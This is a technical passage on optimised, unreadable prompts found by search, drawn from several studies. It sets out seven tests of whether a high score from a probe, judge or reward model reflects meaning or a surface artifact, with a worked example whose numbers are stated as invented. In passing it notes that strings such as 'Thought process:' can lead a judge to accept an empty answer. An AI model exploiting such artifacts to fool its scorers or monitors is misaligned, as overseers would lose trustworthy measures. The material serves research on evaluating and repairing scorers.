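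The general tendency is weaker than this example suggests. In about 3% of all replacements, exactly one word of the continuation changed. Using word vectors to compare meanings, Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the new prompt token was closer to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases. For the original prompt token, the figure was 48%. Both figures should be near 50% if the changes had nothing to do with meaning, so the effect is real but small.

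Shuffling the tokens nearly always led to a very different continuation. On BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts that runs from 0 to 1, the new continuations averaged 0.03, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. The prompts therefore depend on the order of their tokens as well as on which tokens they contain. This is compatible with the Pythia result above, which showed only that shuffling harms readable prompts even more. Some of the order is between neighbouring tokens. When two neighbours also occur side by side in the Pile, the prompt had them in their more frequent order in 60.5% of cases.

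These tests gave much the same results on readable prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, often leaving telegraphic text. The last token was again the most important, and the others included both keywords and fillers. They conclude that the unreadable prompts result from how language models process text in general. The similarity supports this, although the readable prompts averaged 39 tokens and so had more to spare than ten-token prompts.

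Four of the researchers also marked by hand which tokens they considered important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, while the others had a median of 15. Because the annotators had already seen the continuation, this result shows that people can partly explain such a prompt afterwards, but it doesn't show whether they could have predicted its effect.

### Influential tokens, rare tokens and internal traces

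*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, a later study by Melamed, McCabe and Huang, covers 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that its optimised prompts contain no word fragments. For each token in a prompt, they measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without that token.

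One token usually had far more influence than the rest. In base models, it was most often a punctuation mark, and the other influential tokens were most often nouns. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." is a list of 19 words followed by a full stop. Removing the full stop changed the output by 16.2, removing "Bee" by 2.8 and removing any other word by 0.7 or less. In the original sentence, removing the full stop changed the output by 14.8 and removing "Tom" by 7.7. The twin also contains "Tom", but the name has little influence there. Both prompts indicate that a sentence has ended, and the readable one also indicates who the story is about.

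Besides favouring rare tokens, twins use tokens more evenly than readable prompts do. The normalised entropy of a token distribution is its entropy divided by the maximum for the same number of distinct tokens, so a value of 1 means all the tokens are equally frequent. For the story model, it was 0.71 for the readable prompts and 0.90 for the twins. For Pythia-1.4B, the values were 0.80 and 0.93. This difference would be expected even if rare tokens had no special effect, because grammar makes natural sentences repeat words such as "the", while the search doesn't have to follow grammar.

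Melamed, McCabe and Huang also trained linear probes to distinguish twins from readable prompts using the activations at the last token. The probes were highly accurate even with only a few activation values, though the accuracy for each model appears only in charts. As expected, the same kind of probe did no better than chance at separating two sets of readable prompts. It also failed to separate readable prompts from random ones, which is odd because random tokens should be at least as easy to recognise as twins.

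The probes show that the model's activations differ between twins and readable prompts, but not that the model processes twins by a separate mechanism. To test for one, Melamed, McCabe and Huang set the most distinctive activation values to zero. In most layers, this affected the output about equally for both kinds of prompt. The evidence does not support a dedicated "optimized-prompt subspace", according to their university's overview of the work, *Intriguing properties of language models* (George Washington University).

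They also converted the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again at the end. The agreement at the end is unsurprising, because the search selects for similar output. If the model first recovered the original request from the twin and then answered it, one might expect the predictions to converge earlier. But next-token predictions measure meaning only indirectly, so the gap in the middle is only weak evidence that the model doesn't work this way.

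### Memorised associations

The "Phoenix" example worked because the model already associated the city with Arizona. A prompt can be very incomplete if the model has learned the rest from its training data, and *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) gives many examples. Cherepanova and Zou searched for 20-token prompts that would make four chat models reproduce a given text exactly. Their harmless targets were opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, news headlines and opening sentences from company emails, with 200 of each. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

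| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

One successful prompt for LLaMA2-7B contains "wiki", "Road in", "Minnesota" and "edit" among fragments of code and several languages, and one of its fragments begins with "hen". The model answered, "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis, Minnesota, United States." A person asked for the Wikipedia entry on a road in Minnesota beginning with "Hen" might well write the same sentence. A prompt for an email about a changed deal contains "change", "deal" and "thanks". Words like "wiki" and "thanks" indicate the kind of text, and the others narrow the subject.

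A failed prompt illustrates the same mechanism. The target text described *Moskva*, an album by the Russian pop group Glukoza. The prompt included "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio", and Vicuna-7B generated a sentence about an album with the same name by a different Russian band. These cues were enough for the model to reproduce the topic and sentence pattern, but not the group's name.

The results for the three sources are consistent with this account, since Wikipedia sentences are widely copied and formulaic. Datasets whose texts were more predictable to the model were generally easier targets. Longer prompts also helped, presumably because they can hold more cues. When Cherepanova and Zou increased the length from 20 to 30 tokens, the success rate for LLaMA2-7B rose from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia and from 29% to 47% on news.

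But the search can work even when the model hasn't memorised the target word for word. Rakotonirina and colleagues excluded memorised texts by keeping only continuations that differed clearly from the one in the source, and they still found prompts that produced the continuations they kept. General associations, such as the one between Phoenix and Arizona, seem to be enough, at least for short outputs.

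Cherepanova and Zou also report that their prompts have lower entropy than random strings of tokens, lie close together in the model's representation space, and often contain recognisable trigger words. The prompts are therefore not arbitrary, despite their appearance, but they are fragile. Removing a single token reduced the success rate to below 20%, and removing the punctuation reduced it to below 3%.

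This is consistent with the finding that most of the prompts for Pythia-6.9B could lose at least one token without changing the output. Rakotonirina and colleagues chose which token to delete by trying them all. If a fifth of the tokens are prunable, deleting one at random will leave the output intact only about a fifth of the time.

### Strings that a model can translate back

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that unreadable strings carry content. Their search looks for a string x from which several models can recover a given readable text S:

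maximise over x: the sum, over all models M and tasks t, of log P_M(S | x, t)

The search used two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. It started with the words of the original sentence in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them, and then swapped tokens. A typical task is to translate the resulting string into natural language. The sentence "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." became a string that includes "algebra dinner!", "absolutely 7" and "WriteStatus", but also "starfish", "seastar", "arms", "5" and "14".

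Duan and colleagues tested whether the content survived by giving models the strings as background and asking ordinary questions about them. One test used facts about invented entities, so that models could not answer from memory. The other used 100 easy mathematics problems, whose solutions depend on how the numbers relate to each other. The table shows the share of correct answers for five models not used in the search.

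| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: optimised | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
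| Average | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search starts from the shuffled text, so accuracy on that text shows how well a model performs with the original words in the wrong order. On average, the search doubled accuracy on the mathematics problems. What the search added also works on models from other developers, so it is not a quirk of Vicuna or Mistral.

It is less clear what the search added. It may have found patterns that only models can use, or restored some of the word order that the shuffling destroyed. The published examples contain some stretches in normal order, such as "starfish with" followed a little later by "arms". A useful control would be to test only the original words, in the order the search left them.

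Duan and colleagues studied how models process the strings by deleting each token in turn and measuring how much the model's final activation vector changed. In Llama 3 8B, the words from the original text usually mattered more than the added tokens. The activations for a string also became much more similar to those for the original text once the model had read the relevant words of the question. They infer that the model filters out the noise and uses the question to work out how the remaining words belong together.

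### Teaching a model with unreadable instructions

The study's title echoes *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 study of images by Ilyas and colleagues. Duan and colleagues cite it for the finding that image data that make no sense to people can still train a reasonably good classifier. If the same is true of text, a model should be able to learn from unreadable prompts. To test this, Duan and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, made the instructions unreadable and left the answers unchanged.

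GPT-4o compared the responses of models trained on the two versions. It rated the response from the model trained on unreadable instructions as better in 49.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B, so the models were about equally good. However, the readable answers in the training data may account for most of this performance. On a separate benchmark, Duan and colleagues also tested models trained with random or empty instructions.

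| Instructions in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Unreadable | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

For the two smaller models, the unreadable instructions were only two or three percentage points better than no instructions. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B even did better with empty instructions (57.9%) than with readable ones (54.5%). The results for the largest model are much more convincing, because the unreadable instructions beat no instructions by almost 12 points.

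In another experiment, four models trained on unreadable mathematics problems averaged 31.8% accuracy on new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the readable versions. The unreadable strings must therefore have something in common that a model can learn. This could be a shared way of expressing content, or it could be the typical noise that the search produces, which the models may have learned to ignore.

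### Real patterns or by-products of the search

Duan and colleagues believe that unreadable strings contain patterns that are meaningful to language models in general. The alternative is that the strange parts are by-products of the search, and the content is in the ordinary words and associations that remain. Rakotonirina and colleagues are closest to this second view, but add that the remaining keywords and the last token work much as they do in readable prompts.

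Both views predict that many strings will transfer to other models, since any capable model can recognise words like "starfish" and "Minnesota", so transfer alone can't settle the dispute. The views differ on what happens when one removes the strange tokens or the ordinary ones. If the strange tokens are by-products, a prompt should work without them, and a search restricted to ordinary vocabulary should do just as well. If they carry content, a string should work even when it contains none of the original words.

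The evidence on the first prediction is mixed. Some tokens are clearly by-products, since they can be deleted without any effect, and restricting the vocabulary to English produced equally good twins. But about three tokens in ten are fillers, which can't be deleted without effect, and neither view explains these well. They may carry a little information that many tokens share, or they may keep the other tokens at the right distance from each other. If a hundred unrelated words work equally well in a position, the original token probably did not contribute a specific meaning.

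The second prediction has had one direct test. Duan and colleagues repeated their search with the original tokens excluded from both the starting string and the candidates, and found the results "significantly sub-optimal". They blame the limits of current search methods and expect better ones to close the gap. They may be right, because a failed search does not rule out an effective string without the original tokens. But for now, the result favours the view that most of the content is in the original words that survive.

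These successes do not show that other optimised strings have content. Duan and colleagues rewarded a string only if a model could recover the original text from it, and Melamed and colleagues required a string to reproduce a whole distribution of answers. A search that maximises a single reward or a feature's activation requires neither, so equally unreadable strings can differ greatly in how much content they carry.

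## How to test whether a high score reflects meaning

Reading an unreadable string can't show whether it carries content, so this has to be tested by experiment. The seven tests below are ordered roughly by the resources they need. The first four need only the original scorer and edited strings, the fifth needs a second scorer, the sixth needs the model's answers, and the seventh requires retraining. Each can give a wrong result on its own. Before starting, one should turn the string into text, tokenise it again and check that the score is still high, because the edits are all made to text.

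### 1. Compare the string with random strings and natural text

One test compares the optimised string's score with the scores of random strings of the same length, drawn from the vocabulary, and of the highest-scoring passages in a large collection of ordinary text. If random strings score nearly as high, the scorer responds to almost any unusual input. If the optimised string scores far above every natural passage that has the property being measured, it is probably outside the range of the scorer's training data, and an artifact is likely. A score within the natural range could reflect either meaning or an artifact.

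Comparing an optimised string with too few random strings makes its score look more remarkable than it is. In a Gaussian distribution, the highest of 1,000 draws lies on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 76,800 about 4.3. The result of a search that tries 76,800 candidates should therefore be compared with at least as many random strings. It is better still to run the same search against a scorer that measures nothing, such as a random direction or a probe trained on scrambled labels.

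Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used meaningless labels to test probes themselves. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A probe can do this by recognising the word and remembering its usual label, without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. To measure this capacity, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, then attached that label to every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. They define

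selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with the large hidden layer learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

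Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random labels. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although other experiments in the same study suggested otherwise.

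High selectivity can rule out memorisation by the probe, but not a spurious cue in the data, such as a token artifact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but a probe that detects bullet points instead of medical advice would also be highly selective. It would do well on the real labels, because bullets are easy to find in the activations, and badly on random ones.

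Fluent strings need these comparisons as much as unreadable ones do, because cross-entropy doesn't measure whether a score reflects meaning. The fluent phrase "Thought process:" leads some judges to accept an empty answer. Many evil twins convey a request even though they are unreadable.

### 2. Delete tokens one at a time

If f(x) is the score of the string x, the importance of token i is

importance(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

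The score depends on the tokens with large values. It plausibly reflects meaning if those tokens name the property, but more likely reflects a surface cue if they are bullets or stray fragments.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) describe a stricter version, called input reduction, in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word, recalculating the importance of the rest each time, until the model's prediction changed. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still found the right answer in the accompanying passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers scored 31.7 out of 100 when answering the reduced questions, compared with 80.6 for workers who saw the full ones. Other workers preferred the reduced questions to randomly cut ones of the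 same length only 53.7% of the time.

A low importance doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant to the meaning. Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage described the practice sites of two teams. Only "Broncos" identifies the right one, yet it had the lowest importance, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 without it, so the deletion test exposed a fault in the model. Removing one word can also change the importance of another. In a third question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was removed. When two tokens supply the same cue, deleting either may have no effect, so it helps to delete pairs as well.

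Fragility also doesn't show whether a score reflects content or surface features, since many of the prompts that reproduced Wikipedia sentences failed after losing one token. A remnant that looks meaningless can still help with prediction. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers stayed confident with 95% of an image masked. On ImageNet, a standard photo collection, border pixels were enough to train and test a classifier. Such a cue is a real regularity of the dataset. Deletion can locate it, but only data from another source can show whether it holds elsewhere.

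### 3. Keep the meaning and change the surface

One way to test a high score is to paraphrase the string, translate it, change its layout or split it into different tokens, and score each version. Making one change at a time shows which surface feature affects the score. A score that reflects meaning should barely move, but some movement is normal, so the test should include the same edits to natural texts that have the property being scored. The string is suspicious if its score falls much more than theirs.

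That baseline is necessary because a language model's performance can depend on formatting. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the capital letters, separators, spacing and numbering style in prompts with fields such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". With ten random but equivalent formats per task, the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

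In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this sensitivity to the way researchers mark the answers. They tested seven newer models with 12 prompt templates each. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but only 0.005 when another language model compared its answers with the correct ones. Human annotators checked a sample of answers from six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, the result depended on the template, so some real sensitivity remains.

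*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports large differences among four models over 140,000 answers, and finds that accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could parse the answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 was still sensitive to format, but less so than the less capable GPT-3.5.

In images, one can keep an object and replace what surrounds it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes to detect objects such as horses and cars from the activations of an image classifier. Average accuracy was 82.9% on ordinary photos and 55.1% after they swapped the backgrounds, where guessing would give 50%. A probe for horses may have learned to recognise pasture. They also propose a robustness measure:

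R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / |Δz|

Here v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in activations that the edit causes. R is 1 if the edits never change the score and 0 if they change the activations only along v.

This measure needs a baseline too. The probes whose accuracy dropped to 55.1% still had an R of 0.938 for the background swap. In high-dimensional spaces, most directions are nearly perpendicular to any given change, so R is close to 1 even for a meaningless direction. With 1,000 dimensions, a random direction would average about 0.975, so an R of 0.938 is not reassuring.

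An unreadable string is hard to paraphrase because nobody knows what it means, but testers can still change its spacing, capitalisation and tokenisation. They can also ask a language model to translate the string into ordinary language, then score the translation. If the translation has the property and still scores highly, that is evidence that the string has content. However, the model may have added the content itself, so several models should translate the string without being told what the score measures.

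### 4. Keep the surface and change the meaning

This test changes the text's meaning, so a score that reflects meaning should fall. One can negate the text, shuffle its words, replace its key words with others of the same kind, or move the string into unrelated text, as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning words. A score that stays high doesn't depend on the part of the meaning that changed. Together with the previous test, this gives the same two-by-two design that separated context from format in the evaluation-awareness probe.

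The researcher has to decide in advance which edits should change the score. A topic score should survive negation and most shuffling, but a sentiment score should not. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal features that contribute to a sentiment probe's score on film reviews. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. It would fail this test as a measure of sentiment, though it may detect the type of text well.

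If adding "not" changes a score, the cause may be the word itself rather than the change in meaning, because negation words may be cues. In the SNLI classifiers, "nobody" pushed the verdict towards contradiction whatever the sentence meant. Also testing opposites, such as "dull" for "exciting", helps to separate the two explanations. When a string is moved into other text, inserting random tokens at the same place as a control measures how much of the effect comes from the disruption.

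### 5. Score the string with a second probe

A second probe is informative only if it couldn't have learned the same cue, so it should be trained on texts from another source, with different wording and layout. The tester must first check that it works on natural text, since a bad probe's scores will differ from the first probe's on all kinds of text. If the second probe is accurate on natural text but gives the string a low score, the string probably exploits something specific to the first probe's training data.

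Agreement is much weaker evidence when the scorers share training data. Feng and colleagues took 150 SNLI hypotheses that they had shortened for one classifier and gave them to another SNLI classifier with a different design. It chose the same label for 81.3% of them. Suppose a second scorer gives high scores to 90% of strings with content, and also to 81.3% of artifacts. If content and artifact were equally likely beforehand, its agreement raises the probability of content from 50% to only

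0.9 / (0.9 + 0.813) ≈ 53%

If a scorer with independent data gave high scores to only 10% of artifacts, the probability would rise to 90%.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how closely two probes can agree when only one was trained on the concept. For each of 148 objects, they trained an ordinary probe and collected images that it wrongly flagged as containing the object. They then trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second probe detected it in new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

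They attribute this to spurious correlations, such as roads in pictures of cars. That probably explains much of the overlap, but the second probe was trained on images selected by the first, so some similarity was inevitable. Some of the errors may also resemble the object itself and not just its usual background, as when a probe mistakes a donkey for a horse.

More examples of the same kind do not make a probe independent. Noël built pairs of evaluation-awareness probes from separate halves of the same items. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the wording around the items was identical, but only 0.375 when it differed. Noël also estimated how reliably such probes rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited new items with one wording would raise the reliability from 0.018 to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

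The low similarity also means that two probes for the same concept may often disagree, and either could be wrong, so using several probes with different wording and sources is better than using one.

### 6. Check whether behaviour follows the score

A high score usually implies something about how the model will respond. If a probe detects requests for medical advice, the model should answer a high-scoring string with medical advice. One can check this by sampling several answers and having someone who doesn't know the score classify them. For a reward model, the equivalent check is to ask people which answer they prefer.

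If the model's behaviour matches the score, the score is more likely to reflect the prompt's meaning, but the behaviour may have another cause. Graham and colleagues' search, for example, got wrong answers by confusing the model with a second question. A rigid check may also mark a correct answer wrong because it is worded unexpectedly.

A score may correctly reflect what the model represents even if the model doesn't behave accordingly. Palit and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B using transcoders, networks that approximate the output of the model's feed-forward layers as a sum of a few features. They used a method called circuit tracing to find which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next token, then switched off different groups of features.

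| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| only those specific to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| only those specific to the token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| those common to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity score and the next token can evidently change separately. This makes sense when a neutral report quotes an insult, because the model may represent the insult but continue politely. The separation was less clear for truthfulness, and in the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, switching off the features specific to the truthfulness probe did not change the probe's score. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, so a longer answer might have changed even where the next token did not.

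Circuit tracing can also reveal what a probe responds to. One feature contributed to a reasoning probe's score on 71 prompts that needed reasoning and on none that needed only recall. This feature responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the probe may partly detect a type of question. But tracing can miss such cues because it doesn't show features that the transcoder omits or merges with others.

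### 7. Retrain on the failures and search again

The last test examines the scorer more than the string. It involves adding the artifacts to the training data with their correct labels, retraining the scorer, and running a new search with the same budget and several random starts. If the new search finds equally high-scoring artifacts of another kind, the first cue was only one of several. If it finds only strings that pass the other tests, the repair has worked as far as this search can show.

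Feng and colleagues did this for input reduction. They fine-tuned their models to be accurate on ordinary examples and uncertain on the shortened ones, by maximising

Σ log f(y | x) + λ · Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over ordinary examples x with label y and rewards correct predictions. The second sum, weighted by λ, runs over shortened examples x̃ and rewards high entropy H.

They then shortened the inputs again, using the new models. The shortened questions now averaged 4.97 words instead of 2.27, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. The question about Tesla was reduced to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did". Crowd workers' scores on the shortened questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, still far below the 80.6 for full questions. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not produce this improvement, so it came from training on the model's own failures.

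Retesting only the old failures would have been much less informative, and this is the gap in the evidence for the repaired reward models. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues make the same point about probes, that an edit used in training can no longer diagnose a fault. A search may also fail because it is weak. If every unreadable string in the new training data has a negative label, the scorer may learn to reject all unreadable text, including strings with content. The training data should therefore include some unreadable strings that have content, with positive labels.

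### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a probe is meant to detect requests for medical advice. In its training data, most requests came from a forum where people listed their symptoms with bullets. A search finds two strings with high scores:

- the list string: "Please note: • item • item • item"
- the fever string: "kind fiebre 39 }} paracet wieviel mg"

The second mixes German and Spanish words for "child", "fever" and "how much" with a fragment of "paracetamol". All the numbers below are invented. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary text.

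| Test | List string | Fever string |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 1. Best of 100,000 random strings: 4.1; best natural request: 5.0 | above both | above both |
| 2. Largest drops after deleting one token | 1.7 for each bullet | 1.9 for "fiebre", 1.6 for "paracet" |
| 3. Same meaning, new surface | 0.9 with commas instead of bullets | 5.1 as a plain English question |
| 4. Same surface, new meaning | 6.0 with film titles as the items | 0.8 with words about guitars |
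| 5. Second probe, trained on transcripts of phone calls | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| 6. Answers with medical advice, out of 20 | 0 | 17 |
| 7. Score after retraining on bulleted lists without medical content | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The first test doesn't separate the strings, and judging by fluency would give the wrong result, since only the list string is readable. Deletion suggests that the list string's score depends on its bullets and the fever string's on its medical words. The third and fourth tests are the most informative. The list string loses its high score when the bullets are removed and keeps it when the subject changes, while the fever string does the opposite. The second probe was trained on speech, which has no bullets, so its high score for the fever string can't come from layout. The model's answers are consistent with these results. The verdict is "surface" for the list string and "content"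 for the fever string.

A probe that responds to content may still only be recognising medical vocabulary. Replacing "wieviel" ("how much") with "gestern" ("yesterday") tests this, because it turns the request into something closer to a report. If the score drops from 5.8 to 3.1, the probe responds to the request as well as the topic. If it only drops to 5.7, "medical topic" better describes what the probe measures.

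The retrained probe also needs a new search. If this search finds, for example, "1) item 2) item 3) item" with a score of 5.6, the retraining has removed the probe's dependence on bullets but not on lists, and the next round of training data should include numbered lists without medical content.
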